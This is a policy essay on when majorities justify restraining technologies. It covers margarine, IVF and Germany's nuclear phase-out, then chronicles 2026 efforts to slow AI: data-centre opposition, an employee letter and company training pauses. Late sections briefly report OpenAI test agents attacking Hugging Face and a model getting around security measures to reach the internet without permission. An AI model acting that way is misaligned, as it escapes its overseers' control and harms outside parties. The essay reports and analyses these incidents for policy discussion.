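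Like the religious leaders who defended their position, the American dairy farmers in Juma's history opposed margarine to protect their trade. At their urging, Congress taxed margarine from 1886 to 1950, and Wisconsin banned yellow margarine until 1967. Margarine was cheaper than butter, so the cost fell mostly on poorer families. This kind of restraint lets a minority overrule the majority, although its supporters usually said they were protecting the public.

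But the farmers' motives don't prove them wrong. They called margarine unhealthy long before anyone had good evidence, and late in the twentieth century researchers found that the trans fats in many margarines cause heart disease. Translators and illustrators who oppose AI also have a trade to protect, but their arguments may still be sound.

### Hanson's case against a long pause

Robin Hanson has criticised the *long reflection*, a much larger pause than any AI campaign is asking for. Some philosophers propose that humanity use such a pause to work out what is ultimately valuable before making an immensely important and irreversible decision, such as whether to spread to the stars. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes a description in which it might last tens of thousands of years. Toby Ord has suggested centuries or more, and the philosopher William MacAskill perhaps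 a million years.

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) argues that large changes rarely come from one decision that a society could postpone. Many people make small, similar choices, and within a few decades these add up to a change that is extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require controlling those choices everywhere, which Hanson thinks would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear wars or pandemics. People would also grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever.

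This is a strong objection to stopping nearly all change. But Hanson allows that a society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, which is closer to what most Americans want for AI. His point about consensus applies to smaller pauses too. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, for example, a minority of scientists could keep the prohibition going indefinitely if they were numerous enough to prevent broad agreement on safety.

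A related argument is that earlier generations would have vetoed changes that their descendants value. Under the Comstock Act of 1873, Americans who traded in contraceptives faced up to five years' hard labour. A permanent veto then would have denied later Americans the contraceptive pill, whose availability 86 percent of them considered good for society by about 2010, according to Reason.

Not every example supports this argument, though. Americans in the 1920s allowed lead in petrol, and their descendants would probably have been grateful for a ban. The argument is a good reason to let later generations reverse a ban, but a weaker reason to oppose a ban they can reverse.

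### What Germany's phase-out cost

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany immediately shut almost half of its nuclear power plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated what this cost. They used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how much electricity each source would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The researchers then estimated the deaths from the extra air pollution and put a monetary value on them.

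In their working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. Over 70 percent of it came from 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). That implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death, and a lower value would reduce the total. In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

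Germany's wind and solar output grew by more than its nuclear output fell, and the country burned less coal by the end of the decade than at the start, as defenders of the phase-out often point out. But coal use would probably have fallen further if the reactors had stayed open. A better objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. If closing them made politicians build wind farms sooner, the model's estimate of the cost would be too high.

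The benefit was a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents as severe as Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have such an accident about once in 700 years. Leaving waste aside, closing them at a cost of €3 billion a year would break even only if an accident cost €2.1 trillion, more than ten times the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and German reactors may have been safer or more dangerous than average, but the gap is large.

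Germany's nuclear phase-out raised electricity prices, which increased most producers' profits at consumers' expense, according to *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* in the trade outlet World Nuclear News. The outlet adds that the public had little understanding of how much harm air pollution does. If so, ignorance can lead people to restrain the wrong technology as well as to ignore a dangerous one.

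### Does later approval prove the objectors wrong?

People tend to favour what they expect to happen, so they may approve of a technology mainly because it already exists. In that case, later approval would be weak evidence that the technology was a good idea.

Adaptation is a poor explanation for the American figures of August 1978, because Gallup asked its questions less than two weeks after Louise was born, which gave people little time to get used to IVF. Press coverage may have mattered more. *Looking into the Test Tube* argues that pictures like those in the television documentary *To Mrs Brown… A Daughter*, which showed Louise as a bonny six-week-old, tied IVF to happiness and family life. That film can't explain the answers to Gallup's questions, though, because it showed her at an age she reached only after the poll.

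Australian polls cover a longer period. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) found that approval of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001. But people did not warm to every use of the technology over time. In 1982, 32 percent approved of surrogacy when the question didn't mention payment, and in 1993, 30 percent approved of commercial surrogacy. Strong disapproval of using IVF to choose a child's sex rose from 31 percent in 2007 to 40 percent in 2016, according to *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia*.

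Australians evidently distinguished between uses of IVF, which suggests that they judged ordinary IVF on its merits when they approved of it. The comparison is imperfect because Australian rules have largely prevented commercial surrogacy and sex selection, so people had little chance to get used to them.

Public opinion can also turn against restricting a technology. When Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought the decision was wrong. Russia had cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany the year before, and energy was expensive. If later approval of IVF counts against its early critics, later regret about the phase-out should count against that decision, but both opinions may depend on what was in the news.

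### People whom no poll can reach

People killed by a technology can't give their opinion of it, so a poll of survivors will be too favourable. In the extreme case, a technology that killed everyone would leave nobody to regret it. Humanity's record of surviving new technologies is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than it seems.

Much of IVF's future depended on the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. *A Baby Named Louise* cites her autobiography, in which she says it is hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability. Doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days. The newspaper group that bought her parents' story would pay in full only if she was not seriously disabled.

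One healthy baby was weak evidence that IVF was safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thought IVF was equally likely to cause serious defects in 3 percent of babies or in 30 percent. A healthy birth has a 97 percent chance in the first case and a 70 percent chance in the second, so seeing one should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 58 percent. The women who wanted further tests had a reasonable case, even though IVF turned out well.

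Critics also counted about 200 embryos that Edwards and Steptoe, the scientist and the doctor behind the first IVF birth, had transferred without success. To someone who thinks human life begins at conception, the approval polls left out most of those affected. Americans were still divided in 2024, when 49 percent told Gallup that destroying frozen IVF embryos was acceptable and 43 percent that it was wrong.

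Restricting a technology can also harm people who are unable to object. If the working paper is right, the phase-out killed about 1,100 people a year, and their families don't know that it was the cause. If governments had banned IVF, nobody could have polled the children who were never born as a result.

### Must people consent to a risk?

People may object to a risk because nobody asked for their consent, even if the expected benefits are large. Medical research has rules that address this objection. Under the US government's rules of the 1970s, researchers had to tell people at risk in an experiment about its procedures, dangers, benefits and alternatives, and let them withdraw at any time, whereas a family living beside a reactor can withdraw only by moving house.

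By this standard, IVF does fairly well. The Browns chose the procedure, although Steptoe and Edwards required them to agree in writing to a prenatal test, and to an abortion if the test found any abnormality. Their daughter couldn't consent to being conceived, but no child can. It is also unclear how IVF could have wronged her, since she would not have existed without it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. It applies to people whom a technology brings into existence, not to someone who was already alive when a company put her at risk.

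Consent is less useful for choosing between nuclear power and coal, because Germans living near either kind of plant had not individually agreed to its dangers, whether a reactor accident or coal soot. If everyone exposed had to agree, one person could block either source of electricity. A vote is a practical substitute, but a majority can accept a danger that falls on other people, as when a nation votes for a reactor that only one town must live beside. Majority approval is therefore weaker than consent, and an objection from the people most exposed may deserve more weight than a national poll.

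### When a majority's objection should count for more

Four features help show when overriding a majority is most serious. The entries below are judgements, and the last row assumes that developers succeed in building such a machine.

| Technology | Can a society reverse it? | Who bears the harm? | Can people opt out? | What does delay cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | Yes, clinics can stop | Mainly the families who use it | Yes | Some couples grow too old |
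| Margarine | Yes | People who eat it, and dairy farmers | Yes, if shops label it | Dearer food |
| Nuclear power | Partly; waste and contaminated land remain | Neighbours and later generations | Only by moving | Deaths from burning coal |
| AI more capable than people | Perhaps not | Possibly everyone | No | Later cures and other benefits |

People who disliked IVF or margarine could refuse it, and a government could have banned either later if it had proved harmful, so a majority's distaste was a weak reason to stop others from using them. The 63 percent of women who wanted more tests of IVF first had a stronger case, because a child would bear any harm. But for a woman of 38, waiting five years for those tests might have meant never having a child.

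Nuclear power is harder to judge because neighbours can't easily opt out, but delay also kills people who have not agreed to the risk. The size of each danger matters more here than majority opposition. Closing a reactor can also be hard to undo, since dismantling begins soon afterwards.

A majority's objection is strongest against AI more capable than people, if those who fear it are right that it could be irreversible and nobody could opt out. But delay could also lose lives. If such an AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, but might instead kill all eight billion people, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than one in 8,000. Whether to support the delay therefore depends on whether developers would learn even a little about safety in that year or waste it. Since everyone would be exposed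 to the result, developers have little right to settle that question by themselves. Hanson's worry about permanent pauses would still apply, so a halt would need a condition for ending it that developers could meet.

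## Which obstacle is decisive, and what response does each call for?

Suppose most people have a good case for slowing a technology, as they may with AI more capable than people, but it goes ahead at full speed. Campaigners then have to decide how to spend limited time and money. A documentary about what companies are building could help if people don't know about it, but it won't help much if they already know and think nobody can stop it.

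An obstacle is decisive for a group if removing it alone would make the group act. Sometimes no obstacle is decisive. The office worker stands to lose $50,000 if the technology works, and she can join a binding campaign for $100. Suppose she gives the technology a 0.5 percent chance of working and thinks the campaign would raise the chance of stopping it by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign is then worth 25 cents to her. If a demonstration convinces her that the technology has an 80 percent chance of working, the campaign is worth $40. If a good plan convinces her instead that the campaign would raise the chance of stopping it by 20 percentage points, it is worth $50. Neither change alone is enough to make her join, but together they would make the campaign worth $8,000. A researcher who tried each remedy separately would wrongly conclude that neither belief mattered.

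The table takes the obstacles one at a time anyway, because each has its own remedy.

| Obstacle | What should change behaviour if it is decisive | What would count against it | Response | How the response can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Learning what developers are doing | Informed people object but still don't act | Disclosure rules, protection for whistleblowers | Rivals learn how close they are and hurry |
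| Scepticism | Evidence that the technology works | People accept that it works and still don't act | Demonstrations, forecasts, commitments triggered by agreed events | A demonstration attracts investors, or a failed forecast discredits later warnings |
| Fatalism | Seeing somebody slow this technology or a similar one | People think they could win and still stay at home | Feasible plans, visible partial successes | People settle for a success that slows nothing |
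| Misjudged opinion | An accurate count of who agrees | People already know that they are in the majority | Open letters, public votes, published polls | Some people leave the work to all the others |
| Organised interests | An organisation as strong as the industry's, or a decision its lobbyists can't control | Restraint fails even where the industry stays out | Lasting organisations, ballot measures | The industry organises in reply, or large donors choose the campaign's aims |
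| Rivalry | Proof that rivals have stopped | A developer carries on after its rivals have verifiably stopped | Agreements with inspections and penalties | Cheats take the lead, or "only if everyone else does" becomes an excuse |

### Changing what people believe

Disclosure rules make developers publish what they are building and report what goes wrong. Whistleblower protection helps expose what developers would rather leave out, by making it illegal to punish employees who report dangers. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a scientist defected. Legal protection lets employees go to a regulator without taking that kind of risk, though they can report only what someone inside has noticed.

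Disclosure also informs competitors. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI suggests using it, with other tests, to set thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Publishing the figures would show both the public and rivals how fast AI is improving, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, teams that could see each other's progress took fewer precautions. The measure may also miss abilities that a model gains later, such as by running longer on each problem.

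A sceptic needs evidence that the technology works, but she can promise to act on that evidence before she has it if the parties agree on what will trigger the commitment. Suppose an executive sees a 2 percent chance that an AI agent will break into another company within a year, while a critic sees a 50 percent chance. They probably can't agree on a costly limit today, but they could agree on one that takes effect after such a break-in. If the limit would cost the executive's company $100 million, she expects agreeing to it to cost the company only $2 million. The agreement has to define a break-in, and someone outside the company has to judge whether one has happened, because otherwise the company could decide afterwards that it didn't count.

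Fatalists already expect the technology to work, so they learn nothing new from a demonstration. A feasible plan might help if it names someone with the power to carry it out, such as a county board that can refuse a building permit, but a partial success helps more.

Alarming information can make a fatalist less likely to act. Suppose a worker thinks a technology has a 10 percent chance of working, and that a binding campaign would shift the odds of stopping it by 20 points. Campaigning is worth $1,000 to her and costs her $100. She then watches a film about how powerful the technology is and how many billions of dollars back it. The film convinces her that the technology has an 80 percent chance of working, but also that a campaign would shift the odds by only 0.2 points. Campaigning is now worth only $80 to her, so she stays at home, even though she knows more and is more afraid. If the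 film had ended with a credible plan, she might have become an organiser.

Public signals of support can also backfire, because people who would rather not give up a Saturday may decide that enough others will.

### Changing what people can do

Better beliefs don't remove organised interests or rivalry. A well-informed, confident majority still needs an organisation that lasts from one vote to the next, and its opponents will respond. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers tired of losing have begun to fight local opposition and already won some cases.

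Rivals need a way to check on each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access and report whether it keeps its safety commitments. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Evaluators could see when a company begins to train a model, which is almost impossible to check from outside.

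With such checks, companies could each promise to pause if the others do. Fudan University describes a proposal for a pause that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would begin together, under the same conditions and with verification. A laboratory that paused alone would fall behind and achieve much less. But no company has to keep such a promise until all the others are ready, so a company that never wants to pause can safely make one.

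Withholding finished models from release requires less of rivals. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would then have fewer new American models to learn from, so the American lead might last or even grow. It also points out that withholding models wouldn't slow the growth of AI's abilities, which would continue inside the companies.

### AI in 2026

American states had begun to regulate AI before 2026. California's 2025 law sets rules on safety plans and incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The state's legislators already knew of the danger, since they had passed a stricter bill in 2024. New York passed a law similar to California's that takes effect in January 2027. The two laws mainly deal with ignorance, and neither limits how fast companies may develop AI.

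Neighbours of proposed data centres had more effect on what companies could build. Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) reports that the number of opposition groups doubled to 833, in 49 states. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives figures for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) give different estimates for the third quarter.

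| Quarter of 2026 | Source | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stan | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | McLaren | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Third | Random Lengths News | Cancelled | not given | about $130 billion |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Opponents blocked or delayed fewer projects in the second quarter than in the first, yet Random Lengths News reports that cancellations were speeding up by the third. Both can be true if developers gave up on projects in the summer that opponents had delayed in the winter. The two third-quarter estimates differ by a factor of two, and only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Of the 16 stopped projects that McLaren reports, local governments refused seven and ended four with zoning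 bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

Many of the neighbours had learned that somebody wanted to build next door, and had not necessarily changed their minds about AI. Developers cancelled about half of this year's projects that met local opposition. The number of groups could have grown because early victories like these made people less fatalistic, or because there were more proposals to oppose.

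This probably didn't slow AI much in 2026. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI that year. The $260 billion of cancelled projects can't simply be subtracted from that sum, because a data centre's budget may cover several years and a company can build elsewhere. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* quotes Morgan Stanley analysts saying in May that public opposition was becoming a "binding constraint", meaning that companies would build more if the opposition went away. If they are right, the effect on AI will come later, when the unbuilt data centres would have been running.

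Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

The attack was an unplanned demonstration, and it seems to have changed minds inside the industry. Amodei writes that the attack and AI's much faster progress since about the start of the summer persuaded him to slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers how to make powerful ones safe, so nobody could have used the extra time. In the model's terms, he thought a delay would prevent hardly any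 harm, which did not make him a sceptic or simply a fatalist. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

About as many adults thought AI was developing too fast in September as in the spring. People who already object don't need a demonstration to persuade them, though one may make some of them care more.

By the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors, that the signers were naive about China, and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last objection is fair to make against Amodei, who runs a company,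 but less fair against an engineer.

For such an engineer, the letter may have mattered most because it showed how many others had spoken out. In the example of preference falsification, she would stay quiet until more than 70 colleagues had spoken, and now over a thousand people in the industry had. *We Should Slow Down* is by someone who missed the letter because he was on holiday and afterwards declared his support in public. He might have signed anyway, so his case doesn't show that the letter led people to reveal views they had been hiding.

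### The companies slow down, a little

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic later said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* on 19 August that the most advanced work seemed "sort of paused". He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to introduce during the extra time.

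In September OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI says that the pause hurt its ability to compete, and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, which is the problem verification is meant to solve.

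Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued against letting the industry police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares.

The White House mostly left the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Neither the accord nor that autumn's talks between the United States and China set a slower pace, and nothing suggests that Trump had come to want one.

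Voters added to the pressure in November by approving nearly every measure to limit data centres, and McLaren's page links to a report that some leading House Democrats wanted a national moratorium on new ones. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. According to UA.News, it had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

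Even a six-week delay can matter, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each of its most advanced models before using it to make later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company would otherwise finish a new model every 120 days, and each wait delays the next model by its full length. A 14-day wait would then slow the company by about 10 percent, a 60-day wait by a third, and a 90-day wait by 43 percent. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

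Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and they could settle the question if they were free to publish what they saw. The post also gives a good reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had mentioned it in October in the documents for its share sale, where a false statement can bring legal trouble. The post notes that Anthropic released new models in September and November as if nothing had changed, but this is weaker evidence, because a company can delay training its next model and still release one it has already trained.

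OpenAI and Anthropic still want to keep developing AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading on safety also means racing towards superintelligence, which pushes others to race as well.

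Amodei's position suggests that Anthropic has reasons besides rivalry to keep building. He wants AI's benefits, so he might continue even with proof that every rival had stopped. Rivalry better explains why the slowdowns were so short. Both companies accepted some delay without any assurance from the other, but both asked for shared rules before accepting much more.

### Why opponents won most over local sites

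A data centre needs permission from a particular local government, which can refuse it in a single vote. No equivalent body decides whether a company may train its next model. Neighbours can also agree to oppose the permit even if they disagree about AI.

Free riding is less of a problem in local campaigns. Suppose a data centre would lower the value of each nearby house by $5,000, and 100 regular campaigners could together raise the chance of a refusal by 50 percentage points. If each contributes equally, one homeowner adds half a point, which is worth $25 to her, so she will give up an evening she values at $20 even if she thinks only of herself. The selfish office worker in a national campaign of a million people could expect to gain less than a cent.

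Rivalry hardly matters to the neighbours either, because they still win if the company builds 30 miles away. For the same reason, a local victory may do little to slow AI. A developer that needs ten sites and expects to lose half of its proposals can propose 20, and will lose mainly time and money. Refusals slow AI much more when nearly every place refuses at once, so state moratoriums, which were already holding up projects in Texas and New York by October, matter more than a single town's vote.

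People who only want to keep the building away will probably stop campaigning once they succeed. Campaigners who want to slow AI itself would have to persuade them to stay, which is hard when they already have what they wanted.

### What caused what?

The order of events in 2026 suggests that the attack on Hugging Face influenced what followed, but does not prove it. The employees' letter came within weeks of the attack, and Amodei names the attack as one reason for changing his mind. He also cites faster progress, which came in the same summer. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which may have made a reputation for caution more valuable or a delay more expensive.

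Several obstacles also weakened at the same time. Within a few months, people learned what the companies' agents had done, saw how capable the agents were, and saw a thousand employees call for a slowdown and several companies briefly slow down. If Congress limits AI in 2027, it will be very hard to tell which of these mattered most, or whether the limits would have come anyway after the election. No one can observe how fast AI would have advanced in 2026 without the pauses, either.

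Local votes offer a better test. Researchers could compare counties where a ban on data centres narrowly passed with counties where one narrowly failed, since such counties should otherwise be similar. The comparison would show how much bans reduce local construction. To learn whether bans slow AI, researchers would also have to find out where the companies built instead.

### Miller's prediction

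In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that a moral backlash could slow AI more than any law. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence to make people see AI research as evil. Researchers would become ashamed of their work and leave, investors would sell, and landlords, banks and suppliers would turn AI companies away. Strict laws would follow once most people saw AI research that way. He thought this would make AI with general human abilities much less likely by 2043.

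A backlash came sooner than he might have expected, since he thought job losses would probably take 5 to 20 years to provoke one. Most of the shortages he predicted have not followed. More than 1,100 employees asked their government to slow the industry down, which is very different from leaving in shame. According to UA.News, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, the largest such sale in history. Axios quotes a note from the investment bank Jefferies saying that trouble over data centres was "sapping confidence" among investors, but they were worried about delays, not about being seen with evil people.

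Miller's idea that suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies was closer to what happened. The refusals came mostly from neighbours and councils, who withheld permission largely because of electricity bills, water and noise. Miller also expected the backlash to spread across the world. But according to Stanford University figures cited by Axios, the share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025.

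His prediction runs until 2043, so one year can't refute it, and a wave of unemployment could still produce the stigma he described. One reader replied in 2023 that public outrage would focus on the misuse of ordinary AI rather than on the most dangerous work, and so would not slow that work enough to matter. So far, that reader has been closer to right. The public has mostly blocked the construction of buildings, while the delays in training the most powerful models came from the companies that develop them.
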